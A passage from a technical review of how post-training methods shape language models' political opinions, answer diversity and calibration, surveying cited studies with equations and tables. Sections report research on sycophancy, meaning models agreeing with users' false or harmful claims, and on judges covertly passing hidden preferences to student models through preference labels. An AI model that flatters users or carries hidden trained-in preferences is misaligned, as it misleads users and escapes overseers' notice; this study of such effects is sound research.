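Some methods removed an opinion the model had already learned more easily than others. A second round of supervised tuning on roughly balanced data made even a strongly partisan model neutral. After DPO on balanced data, the model stayed close to its original side, and an extreme model needed a clear majority of opposing answers to become neutral. In some training sequences that included GRPO, no mixture of answers made the model neutral. This fits the formula, because a model that always gives the same answer never produces the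 alternative that GRPO would have to reward.

The first stage also had effects that the final answers didn't show. When models that sided with Democrats after two stages were told to give the Republican answer, 39% of the relevant answers changed if the model had been neutral after its first stage, but only 14% changed if it had leaned Democratic from the start.

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, studied more ordinary training data and also found that supervised tuning has the most influence on a model's values. They used GPT-4o to classify answers on issues such as immigration as supportive, opposed or neutral. When they tuned Llama 3 3B on WildChat, a set of real conversations with ChatGPT, the share of neutral answers on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, mostly very early in training.

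Bhatia and colleagues used UltraFeedback for preference training. Their paper's general description of these methods refers to human-annotated preference data, but GPT-4 produced UltraFeedback's labels, so the results concern AI feedback. The paper describes the effect of preference training as minimal, which seems to understate it. PPO increased support for action on climate change by 20 points, and SimPO, a variant of DPO without the frozen reference model, increased it by 27. DPO changed support by only 1 point but increased opposition by 10.

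They argue that the effect is generally smaller because the preferred and rejected answers in such datasets usually take similar positions, so the labels contain little information about values. When they built pairs whose answers took clearly different positions, preference training did reshape the model's values. Liu, Xu and colleagues' survey answers have this contrast by design. How much preference training changes a model's values therefore seems to depend more on the contrast within the pairs than on whether a person or a model labelled them, although neither study compares human and model labels directly.

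### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is inappropriate agreement with the user, such as endorsing a false claim. Researchers often blame it on human raters, on the theory that people reward answers that agree with them. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) checked this theory in three sets of human preference labels in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. A model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored how agreeable each answer was.

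The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the more agreeable answer was preferred than the less agreeable one. Ties were the most common outcome in all three datasets.

| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's crowdworkers) | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena (public users) | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
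| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

People slightly preferred agreement, but often when the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that this weakens the simple theory. However, the Chatbot Arena figure for invalid moral claims is still large, and those are exactly the cases where agreement does harm. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train a model on any of these labels, so their study doesn't show how much sycophancy the labels would cause.

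The researchers trained models with AI judges. They picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, because these seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers. For each value, Claude Opus wrote one grading rubric that emphasised it and another that emphasised its opposite. The instructions to Claude didn't mention sycophancy, but the social harmony rubric rewarded answers that avoid contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong".

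Llama 3.2 3B was trained with GRPO for 1,000 steps under each rubric. The rate of inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the emphasising rubrics, 36.9% with the opposite rubrics and 37.9% with a neutral judge. The gap between the two kinds of rubric was 0.3 percentage points after 10 steps, 1.7 after 500 and 3.0 after 1,000, so it was still growing when training stopped. With 20 randomly chosen values, the effect varied in direction.

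AI feedback can thus teach sycophancy when the written criteria reward it, but this doesn't show that AI labels are worse than human ones. The human labels were audited but not used to train a model, while the AI judges were given rubrics chosen to reveal a problem. Training also doesn't account for all sycophancy. In a separate test of 14 finished models, putting a short profile of the user before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points.

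### What the judge passes on

The judges in the sycophancy experiment were following their rubrics, but a judge can also transmit a preference that is in neither its criteria nor the answers. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with two copies of Qwen2.5 7B. One copy, the student, wrote five continuations of a number sequence. The other, the judge, had a prompt saying that it loved a particular animal, such as cats.

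A program labelled the pairs using the judge's probabilities, not a written verdict. It measured how much more probable each list of numbers was under the cat-loving prompt than under a neutral one, then labelled the list with the largest increase "preferred" and the one with the smallest "rejected". After DPO on these pairs, the student was more likely to choose cats in multiple-choice questions about its favourite animal, and swapping the labels made it less likely to. Among the animals tested, the effect was weakest for pandas. This is an unusually favourable test, because subtracting the neutral prompt's probabilities isolates the hidden preference. The paper's work on judges that write out a verdict is only preliminary.

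*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) removed that subtraction and used GRPO. The student, a model of 1 to 2 billion parameters, wrote invented syllables or numbers. Its reward was the probability that the judge, a copy of the same model with a preference for one animal, assigned to the text. To isolate the effect of the animal, Kim and Choi compared each run with one whose judge preferred a different animal.

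To a first approximation, one training step changes the student's preference in proportion to

$$\sum_i A_i\, k_i$$

where $A_i$ is the relative reward of text $i$ in its group, and $k_i$ measures how much more probable that text would become if the student liked the animal slightly more. The preference spreads only if the judge favours texts with a high $k_i$. When the judge and the student are copies of one network, this can happen even with strings of numbers.

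Kim and Choi found the effect in 17 of the 46 combinations they could test. It disappeared in both combinations where they removed only the part of the reward that differed between the two judges. The effect was also small, with a typical shift changing the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 7%, and the animal named in the student's sampled answers rarely changed. With judges that favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers, the preference had moved in the judge's direction in 4 of 12 combinations by the end of training and in the opposite direction in 2.

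They detected no transfer when the judge came from another model family or was a larger model, even one from the student's own family. Preferences seem to transfer more easily through text. Liu, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned small models on a partisan Llama model's answers to ordinary tasks, including mathematics problems. The students' opinions moved towards the teacher's, even when the students came from other model families.

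Preference labels can also pass on more familiar biases, which can spread beyond the training task. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes an experiment with increasing amounts of gender bias in the labels for job recommendations. Ordinary neural reward models passed the bias on to the language model, where it also affected film recommendations. Reward models restricted to a fixed set of rubric scores passed on much less of it, because the rubric could not record which gender an answer favoured.

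Using a model as its own judge, as Lee and colleagues did for helpful dialogue, avoids the need for a stronger model. But Kim and Choi detected hidden transfer in this same setup. The judges in that study rewarded probable text and had no criteria, so the effect could be weaker or stronger with a judge that scores helpfulness.

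## Does tuning narrow the range of answers a model gives?

Tuned models usually give less varied answers than their base models, but how much less, and which training stage is responsible, differs a great deal between models and depends on how researchers measure variety. This narrowing can make agreement between repeated answers to the same question a less useful measure of confidence. If training makes a model repeat one answer whether or not it knows the subject, agreement is high on every question and no longer separates right answers from wrong ones.

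### Counting tokens and counting meanings

Token entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

$$H = -\sum_{v} p(v)\,\log p(v)$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. Entropy is 0 when one token is certain and $\ln 4$, or 1.39, when four tokens are equally likely. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, convert it into a branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens. They average the entropy over the $N$ positions in an answer and take the exponential:

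$$B = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} H_t\Big)$$

Suppose an answer has two tokens, with four equally likely options for the first and only one for the second. The average entropy per token is 0.69, so the branching factor is 2. A model with two equally likely options for each token has the same branching factor, so the number doesn't show how the options are spread across the answer.

It also does not show whether the choice changes the answer or only its wording. Researchers measure variety in meaning by sorting sampled answers into semantic clusters, which are groups of answers with the same meaning. They calculate semantic entropy by applying the entropy formula to the clusters' shares of the samples. The table shows three imaginary models that each answer a question about the capital of Australia ten times.

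| Ten samples | Clusters | Sampling agreement | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 Canberra, 3 Sydney, 1 Melbourne | 3 | 0.6 | 0.90 |
| 10 Canberra, in several wordings | 1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 10 Sydney, in several wordings | 1 | 1.0 | 0 |

The second model is right and the third is wrong, but their samples give the same confidence. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets, the answer is wrong in nearly half of the cases where all the samples agree.

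### Where the narrowing happens

Yang and colleagues found that tuned models in the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families had branching factors two to five times lower than their base models. The gap was largest at the start of an answer, where it could be as wide as 12 for the base model and 1.2 for the tuned one. Meta hasn't released the versions between the stages of tuning, so researchers can't tell from these models which stage caused the drop.

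The Allen Institute released versions of Olmo 2 from each stage of its training, in which the preference labels came mainly from a language model. Yang and colleagues had each version continue 11 story plots and measured how much each stage reduced the branching factor, which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step.

| Model | Reduction from supervised tuning | Reduction from DPO |
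|---|---|---|
| Olmo 2 7B | 42.3% | 20.5% |
| Olmo 2 13B | 14.9% | 25.6% |

Supervised tuning narrowed the range of answers more than DPO did in the smaller model, but less in the larger one. In another set of open models, the branching factor fell from 4.05 to 2.35 with supervised tuning, then to 2.17 with either DPO or PPO. The second drop was smaller with a version of DPO that repeatedly collects preferences on the model's newest answers. None of these comparisons separates the effects of human labels from those of AI labels.

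A broader study suggests that the supervised examples largely determine when answers lose variety. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) collected 16 answers per prompt from versions of Olmo 3 7B across 15 tasks. They used an embedding model to turn each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured the average distance between answers. The table gives each stage's effect as a share of the base model's variety.

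| Version | Supervised tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasoning) | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct (chat) | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |

The Think and Instruct versions ended up with similar variety in their answers but lost variety at different stages. Think learned from the answers of only two teacher models, while Instruct's examples came from a wider range of sources. Instruct's supervised tuning started from the Think model after its own supervised stage, and regained a median of 40% of the lost variety. This fits the conclusion of *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) that supervised tuning doesn't inherently narrow a model's range of answers. Tuning can increase variety when a model's answers vary too little for the task and reduce it when they vary too much.

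One possible reason DPO reduced variety more in Instruct than in Think is that a GPT judge labelled about half of Instruct's preference pairs and none of Think's. Karouzos and colleagues instead attribute the difference to Think having little variety left for DPO to remove. The two versions differed in both preference data and starting model, so comparing them can't show which mattered.

Models that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, without supervised examples or preference pairs, kept 93% of the base model's variety on average but were much less accurate. They solved 50–61% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, compared with 93% for Think.

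### Ten samples in one cluster

*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) is the most direct test of how tuning affects agreement among sampled answers. Liu sampled ten answers to each of 790 questions from TruthfulQA, a set designed to provoke common misconceptions. The model was apparently Qwen3 14B, a tuned model from Alibaba. On 40% of the questions, all ten answers fell into one cluster.

Liu then tested how well two signals separated right answers from wrong ones: semantic entropy over the ten samples, and the average token entropy of one answer generated by always choosing the most probable token. The table gives the AUROC for each signal, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

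| Questions | Semantic entropy | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|
| All samples in one cluster (40%) | 0.500 | 0.603 |
| Several clusters (60%) | 0.572 | 0.587 |
| All questions | 0.548 | 0.599 |

The 0.500 is automatic because every question in that row has a semantic entropy of 0. The second row matters more for Liu's argument. Even when the answers varied, the variation was a poor predictor of whether they were right, so uniform answers can't be the only reason that sampling works badly here. Token entropy was not much better. It worked in half of the 24 question categories, but its relationship to correctness was reversed in the other half.

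The 40% figure also depends heavily on the method. Liu capped answers at 40 tokens and put two answers in the same cluster if they shared enough two-character sequences. Short answers overlap more easily. In a subset of 50 questions, the answers all fell into one cluster for 32% of questions with the 40-token cap, 10% with a cap of 100 and 8% with a cap of 200.

Other ways of clustering gave very different results. Character overlap put all ten answers in one cluster for 28.5% of 200 questions. When a language model had to confirm that two answers logically implied each other, the figure was 6–9%. With embeddings, it ranged from 18% to 95.5%, depending on how similar two answers had to be. Liu treats the high embedding figures as evidence that character overlap understates the problem, but the logical test suggests that it overstates it.

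Liu also compared two embedding models on another 50-question test. One model grouped all the answers into a single cluster for 78% of questions and the other did so for 92%, but their cluster counts for individual questions were almost uncorrelated (0.033). Liu sees the comparison as independent confirmation. It is weak confirmation, because anyone using sampling agreement needs to know which answers to distrust, and the two models show little agreement on that. The correlation may be low partly because most of the counts were 1.

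Comparisons between models are more reliable when they use the same method. When answers were grouped by character overlap, those from the base version of Qwen3 14B formed a single cluster on 1% of 200 questions, against 28.5% for the tuned version. The base version averaged 9.3 clusters and the tuned version 3.6. Some of this gap may come from base models adding unrelated text after an answer, which character overlap would count as a different answer. Liu says that the base model's responses were factually meaningful but doesn't report how many contained such text.

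### Differences between models

Tuned models from other families showed much less of the effect. On the same 200 questions, the single-cluster rate was 5.5% for Llama 3.2 3B and 1.0% for Mistral 7B. Alibaba hasn't released a version of Qwen3 14B with supervised tuning alone, so Liu looked at the separate stages in two other families.

Zephyr is an assistant built on Mistral 7B and trained with DPO on UltraFeedback, whose preference labels came from GPT-4. Tülu 3's preference labels came mostly from GPT-4o.

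| Model and stage | Single-cluster rate | Average clusters | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base model | 0.0% | 9.28 | 1.175 |
| After supervised tuning | 1.5% | 8.63 | 1.055 |
| After DPO (Zephyr) | 4.0% | 8.01 | 0.776 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base model | 0.0% | 9.46 | |
| After supervised tuning | 0.0% | 9.02 | |
| After DPO and reinforcement learning (Tülu 3) | 0.5% | 9.31 | |

Liu concludes that DPO causes the collapse and supervised tuning doesn't. The Zephyr figures only partly support this. The rise from 1.5% to 4.0% is a change from three questions to eight, and the two stages reduced the average number of clusters by almost the same amount. But DPO lowered token entropy more than twice as much as supervised tuning did. The entropy values are equivalent to about 3.2 effective choices per token for the base model, 2.9 after supervised tuning and 2.2 after DPO.

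Tülu 3 shows almost none of this narrowing. Only one question in 200 had a single cluster of answers, and the later training stages slightly increased the average number of clusters. AI-made preference labels therefore don't always make answers uniform. Liu attributes the difference from Zephyr to the training recipe. The evidence fits that explanation but doesn't show which part of the recipe is responsible. Tülu 3 used different preference data and added a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and Liu didn't test the version between DPO and that stage.

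That final stage slightly increased variety in Olmo 3 Think and reduced it in Olmo 3 Instruct. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) reports that such training reduces the variety of a model's output, while supervised tuning and DPO expand its internal representations. Expansion here means that the network's internal activity uses more independent directions across many inputs. A model could do this and still give the same answer to each question every time, so the finding is consistent with the narrowing in other studies.

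All of Liu's experiments used models compressed to 4-bit precision, apart from small checks at 8-bit, and the largest model had 14 billion parameters. The other studies support the finding that tuning narrows a model's output, but they don't support attributing the narrowing to DPO alone, and none repeats the 40% measurement.

### Why the range narrows

Yang and colleagues propose that tuning mostly steers a model towards predictable kinds of text that it could already write. Opening with "Sure", for example, leads into a standard helpful reply, which leaves fewer plausible ways to continue. To test this, they had the base version of Llama 3 70B write answers, but a small tuned model supplied a word whenever the base model gave no word a high probability. Most of these words came near the start, and the branching factor then fell quickly. A few words can evidently produce much of the narrowing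 without changing the larger model, though this doesn't show that tuning works the same way.

The supervised examples are another likely cause, since a model that imitates two teachers learns only the range of answers those teachers give. Preference labels can also reduce variety, because they don't penalise a model for giving the same good answer every time.

The labels may also favour conventional text directly. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call this typicality bias and attribute it to people's preference for the familiar, which psychologists have documented. They model the reward as an answer's real quality plus a bonus for being probable under the base model. Training on this reward makes probable answers even more probable, even when a less usual answer is just as good. Collecting more labels doesn't help, because a reward model that fits the labels perfectly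 also learns the bonus.

The evidence comes from HelpSteer, a dataset of answers that people rated, but reports disagree about the size of the effect. The Decoder's *Verbalized sampling is a simple prompt technique meant to make AI responses* reports that across 6,874 pairs, raters "almost always" chose the answer that base models found more probable. Analytics Vidhya reports that raters preferred typical answers 17–19% more often, even when both answers were equally correct. If that figure is a ratio, raters chose the typical answer in about 54 of every 100 pairs. That preference is slight, but it can still matter because training applies it across a whole dataset.

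Judge models may also have typicality bias, a preference for familiar text, since familiarity may be why some of them favour their own writing. Zephyr learned from GPT-4's labels, so this bias can explain its narrowing only if GPT-4 has it too. The HelpSteer result doesn't test that. The training objective can also concentrate a model's probability on fewer answers, even when the labels are unbiased.

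### When one answer is right

A narrower range isn't always a fault. Yang and colleagues point out that for arithmetic or factual questions, a low branching factor may just mean that the model has concentrated its probability on the correct answer. A narrower range is harder to defend for stories. Olmo 3's base model wrote the equivalent of 6.9 distinct stories in 16 attempts, and the tuned versions wrote about 2.6. A GPT judge still preferred the tuned models' stories in over 97% of comparisons.

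Karouzos and colleagues separated real narrowing from the removal of mistakes by measuring variety among correct answers only. If tuning had just removed mistakes, the correct answers would still vary as much as before. On HumanEval, a set of coding problems, real narrowing accounted for less than 10% of the lost variety. The share was 57–64% for mathematics and 83% for instructions with checkable requirements, such as a word limit. The mathematics figure partly reflects fewer ways of explaining the same final answer, which doesn't affect how often sampled final answers agree.

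Whether greater agreement among a model's answers justifies more confidence depends on how much accuracy rises with it. On GSM8K, taking the majority answer from 16 samples improved the base model's accuracy by 24 percentage points, because its right answers matched while its wrong ones varied. Think gained only 0.4 points, but it was already right 93% of the time, so its near-unanimous answers were mostly justified. On TruthfulQA, Think's answers had 79% less variety than the base model's, and majority voting made every model less accurate. The samples often agreed on the misconception that the question was designed to test.

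## Why are base models calibrated, and why can preference training undo it?

Agreement among a model's sampled answers is a useful measure of confidence only if it rises and falls with accuracy. It usually does in base models, even though nobody trains them for this. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) traces this property to the pretraining loss. Preference training has a different objective, and its ideal solution can make a model much more confident in an answer without making the answer more likely to be right.

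### An adjustment that lowers the loss

Pretraining minimises cross-entropy loss, the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the text that actually came next. Suppose a base model is overconfident on a group of trivia questions. On each of them, 70% of its samples give the same answer, but this favourite answer is right only 60% of the time. The part of the loss that depends on the split between the favourite answer and all the others is

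$$-0.6 \ln 0.7 - 0.4 \ln 0.3 = 0.696$$

If the model lowered the favourite answer's share to 60% and raised the others in proportion, this would fall to

$$-0.6 \ln 0.6 - 0.4 \ln 0.4 = 0.673$$

No other share gives a lower loss. At 50%, for example, the loss is back up to 0.693. Overconfidence and underconfidence both raise the loss, so training that keeps lowering it should tend to remove them. Statisticians call a loss "proper" if giving the true probability minimises it.

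Nakkiran and colleagues prove a general version of this argument. They consider adjustments that raise or lower the total probability of the model's top answer by an amount that depends only on how confident the model already is. A model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no such adjustment would lower its loss, a condition they call local loss optimality. Even a model that has learned little can meet this condition by spreading its probability widely.

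The theorem covers only a model's confidence in its most probable answer. A stricter kind of calibration would require the right probability for every possible answer. That would involve far more adjustments, which Nakkiran and colleagues think are too many for a model to learn.

### Predicting an answer before writing it

An adjustment may be hard for a language model to learn even if it would lower the loss. The model outputs probabilities only for the next token, and the same answer can begin with many different tokens, so the model never directly outputs a probability for "Paris" as an answer.

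Suppose a model answers a question about the capital of France with either "Paris" or a sentence that starts with "It's". Each opening has probability 0.5, and the "It's" sentence goes on to name Paris 40% of the time. The total probability of answering Paris is $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.7$. The table shows what has to change to bring this total down to 0.6.

| Probability | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
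| Opening with "Paris" | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Opening with "It's" | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Naming Paris after "It's" | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Answering Paris in any wording | 0.70 | 0.60 |

To make these changes, the network needs an internal estimate of the 70% total before it writes the first token, and of the 40% after it writes "It's". It only has to estimate how its own answers are likely to be distributed, not which answer is right. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore predict that a base model will be calibrated on questions where it can estimate this distribution from the question alone.

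Their full argument has three steps, and they have proved only one of them completely.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Calibration is equivalent to having no adjustment of this kind that lowers the loss | Proved |
| Pretraining leaves no helpful adjustment that the model could easily have learned | Assumed, with a proof of a weaker, related result |
| The adjustments are easy to learn if the model can predict the spread of its own answers | Conjectured, with a proof that a small circuit can make them when it has those predictions |

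The assumption in the second row seems reasonable, but it doesn't hold for every network trained with cross-entropy loss. Guo and colleagues' image classifiers were trained with this loss and were overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the difference to when training stops. Classifier developers care about the number of mistakes and often keep training after the loss on new images starts to rise, while language model developers watch the loss on new text and stop before it rises. By the same reasoning, supervised tuning that repeats a small set of examples many times could make a language model overconfident.

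The argument also requires the questions to resemble the training text. Pretraining matches a model's probabilities to what people write, which may be false. Nakkiran and colleagues wouldn't expect base models to be calibrated on TruthfulQA, for example, because it contains common misconceptions. A model could also be overconfident about trivia and underconfident about mathematics, so that the errors cancel out on average. To correct each error separately, the model has to distinguish trivia questions from mathematics questions, which is easy because they are so different.

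### Tests on base and tuned models

Nakkiran and colleagues tested their predictions in more than 650 evaluations of open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, including the Qwen, Mistral and Llama families. They used two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and the harder OpenMathInstruct-2, and two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Each prompt included five solved examples. The models had to answer in a word or phrase, in a full sentence or, for mathematics only, after reasoning step by step.

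They sampled 50 answers per question, grouped them by meaning, and took the level of agreement as the model's confidence. They marked the model correct if the largest group's answer was right. They measured calibration with a smoothed version of ECE that doesn't sort answers into bins.

Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered immediately, in either a phrase or a sentence. Models with a billion parameters or fewer were about as well calibrated as large ones. Earlier studies found that larger base models are better calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but those studies measured confidence from a single token.

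Many of the tuned models were miscalibrated, and most of these were overconfident. These models come from different companies and went through different combinations of training stages, so we can't tell from them which stage caused the miscalibration. To separate the stages, Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, a version with supervised tuning, and Zephyr, which had supervised tuning followed by DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated.

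This fits the theory, because supervised tuning uses the same proper loss as pretraining. The DPO loss also contains a logarithm, but it scores predictions of which of two answers the judge preferred. It doesn't compare the probability of "Paris" with how often "Paris" is right. The evidence comes from a single family of models, and Zephyr's judge was GPT-4, so it concerns AI feedback, although the paper discusses the problem in terms of reinforcement learning in general. The abstract describes the damage from such tuning as systematic, but the theory only removes the reason to expect calibration and doesn't rule it out.

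Step-by-step reasoning also disrupted calibration, even in base models. On a mathematics problem, a model usually can't predict its final answer until it has worked through the steps, so the condition for calibration fails. The base models became underconfident because their most common answer was right more often than their confidence implied. For example, if 30 of 50 solutions reach the right answer and the other 20 make various mistakes, the model's confidence is 0.6. When this happens on most questions, the most common answer is almost always right, so accuracy is higher than confidence. The mathematics itself wasn't the cause, since the same base models were calibrated on the same problems when they had to answer immediately. Tuned models that reasoned step by step were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2.

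Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the condition more directly. For each of five Qwen2.5 base models, they trained a small add-on to reproduce the distribution of the model's final answers to GSM8K problems without writing out any steps. They repeated this for all three answer styles, giving 15 combinations. Calibration was good where the add-on succeeded and poor where it failed, which was mainly with step-by-step reasoning. This supports the mechanism but doesn't prove it, since there are only 15 points, all from one family of models.

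### The ideal result of preference training

The ideal model under the KL-penalised objective, as the comparison of feedback with imitation showed, multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. The proof is short. For one prompt, define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives $r(y) = \beta \ln \pi^*(y) - \beta \ln \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y) + \beta \ln Z$. Substituting this for the reward in the objective cancels the terms that contain $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and leaves

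$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the model in training. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best model under this objective. Physicists call $\pi^*$ the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and control theorists derived similar results in the 2000s. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces this history and concludes that language model researchers largely rediscovered the result.

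*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) describes the effect as "exponentially tilting" the starting model by the reward. The adjustments in Nakkiran and colleagues' theorem are also tilts. Pretraining tends to produce a model whose loss can't be lowered by any simple tilt of its confidence. Preference training then applies a new tilt, and the reward determines its direction and size.

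For two answers A and B, $Z$ cancels and the formula becomes a rule about odds:

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)} \times e^{(r(A) - r(B))/\beta}$$

Suppose the starting model gives A a probability of 0.7 and B a probability of 0.3, the reward model scores A one point higher, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The starting odds are 2.33, and the reward multiplies them by $e^{2}$, or 7.39. The new odds are 17.2, so A's probability rises to 0.945, whether A is right or wrong.

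These are probabilities of complete texts, whereas sampling agreement depends on the total probability of all the texts that give the same answer. Tilting multiplies this total by the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over those texts. If a judge likes long texts, and the model can argue for Canberra and Sydney at equal length, both totals grow by the same factor and the odds between the two answers stay the same, so a preference for length alone doesn't have to affect sampling agreement. The odds change when the reward favours one of the answers, or a feature that is more common in texts giving that answer.

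Familiarity is one likely example. Zhang and colleagues modelled typicality bias as a bonus for answers that are probable under the base model. Suppose the bonus is $\beta \ln \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$, the starting model has the base model's probabilities, and each answer has only one wording. Tilting then squares every starting probability and rescales the results. A split of 0.7 to 0.3 becomes 0.49 to 0.09, which rescales to 0.845 to 0.155. The model becomes more confident in the answer it already favoured, but its accuracy doesn't change.

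### When the extra confidence is justified

Higher probabilities make a calibrated model overconfident only if its accuracy doesn't rise to match. For example, suppose the starting model answers many questions with two possible answers each. It gives its first choice probability 0.7 and is right 70% of the time, so it is calibrated. The reward model always scores one answer one point higher than the other, and $\beta$ is again 0.5. If the higher-scoring answer is the starting model's first choice, its probability rises from 0.7 to 0.945. If it is the other answer, its probability rises from 0.3 to 0.76 and it becomes the new first choice.

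| Answer that the reward model favours | Average confidence after training | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Always the starting model's first choice | 95% | 70% |
| One of the two at random | 85% | 50% |
| The right answer on 88% of questions, with errors unrelated to the model's | 88% | 88% |
| Always the right answer | 89% | 100% |

The first two rows show overconfidence, and the last shows underconfidence. In the third row, the model becomes more accurate and stays calibrated. This is because the odds formula has the same form as Bayes' rule for updating a probability with new evidence, so multiplying the odds by 7.39 is appropriate if the evidence is 7.39 times as likely to favour the right answer as the wrong one. A source that is right 88% of the time comes very close, with a ratio of about 7.3 (0.88 divided by 0.12).

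Preference training can therefore damage calibration if the reward favours wrong answers, or if it favours right ones but changes the odds by more than its reliability justifies. A judge model that shares the starting model's misconceptions comes close to the case in the first row, because its preferences add little new evidence about the facts. Developers normally choose $\beta$ for the quality of the resulting answers, so there is no reason to expect the size of the tilt to match the reward model's reliability on factual questions.

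### How consistent labels increase confidence

The size of a reward gap depends partly on how consistent the labels are. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, if a share $p$ of the labels favour A, the gap that fits them is $\ln(p/(1-p))$. Substituting this into the odds formula, with equal starting odds, gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The table shows the final probability of A for different label splits and values of $\beta$.

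| Labels that favour A | Reward gap | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| 65% | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.775 | 0.998 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 0.95 | 0.997 | >0.999 |

At $\beta = 1$, the model reproduces the proportions in the labels, and with a smaller $\beta$ it exaggerates them. In AlpacaFarm, the human labels were about as inconsistent as labels drawn from a 73–27 split, and the labels from the single GPT-4 judge were about as inconsistent as labels drawn from a 92–8 split. At $\beta = 0.5$, these splits become 88–12 and 99–1.

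A model can reproduce the label proportions and still be miscalibrated. If, on every question in a group, 65% of judges prefer the right answer, a model trained with $\beta = 1$ gives that answer 65% confidence each time, even though its first choice is always right. Label proportions measure how much the judges agree, which may differ from the chance that the popular answer is correct.

### Preference collapse

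For questions of taste or opinion, a developer may want the model to reproduce the label proportions. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, give the example of a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish. The right decision may depend on whether customers are split 90–10 or 20–80, so a model that always reports the majority's choice is of little use. In the extreme case, which they call preference collapse, a model almost ignores the minority's preference.

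Xiao and colleagues show that standard RLHF can produce this overconfidence even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. A small $\beta$ is one cause, since at $\beta = 0.1$ any preference above 70% becomes a probability above 99%. They add that real reward models often overfit their training labels, in which case dividing the reward by $\beta$ may partly correct the scores instead of distorting them.

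The other cause is the starting model, which matters even at $\beta = 1$. Suppose 60% of people prefer tea to coffee, but the starting model recommends coffee 80% of the time. The odds for tea after training are $0.25 \times 1.5 = 0.375$, so the trained model recommends tea only 27% of the time. If the starting model never recommends tea, no finite reward can change that. Replacing the KL penalty with other common measures of divergence doesn't remove this bias.

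Xiao and colleagues compared the probabilities that Llama 2 7B and the older OPT 1.3B gave to two sampled responses to each prompt. These starting models usually gave one response almost all the probability, while the reward models' preferences were more evenly split. The researchers suspect that differences in length cause this, since each extra token lowers a response's probability. If so, the result is weak evidence about factual answers, because the total probability of an answer combines many wordings.

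Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with an entropy bonus. The optimal model then gives each response a probability proportional to $e^{r}$, which matches the reward model's preferences whatever the starting model was. Using this objective directly sometimes produced nonsense, including one answer that repeated "thank" over and over. Without the penalty, nothing kept the model close to natural language, and the reward model gave unreliable scores to meaningless text.

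A revised version keeps the KL penalty for responses to which the starting model assigns very low probability. At the best settings, it reduced the mismatch with the reward model by 29% for Llama and 41% for OPT. The reward models were trained on human labels in Anthropic's dialogue dataset, so collapse isn't specific to AI feedback. The experiments didn't test factual accuracy. They also don't show whether a smaller $\beta$ makes collapse worse, because changing $\beta$ also changed the preferences that the models had to match.

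### When the labels never disagree

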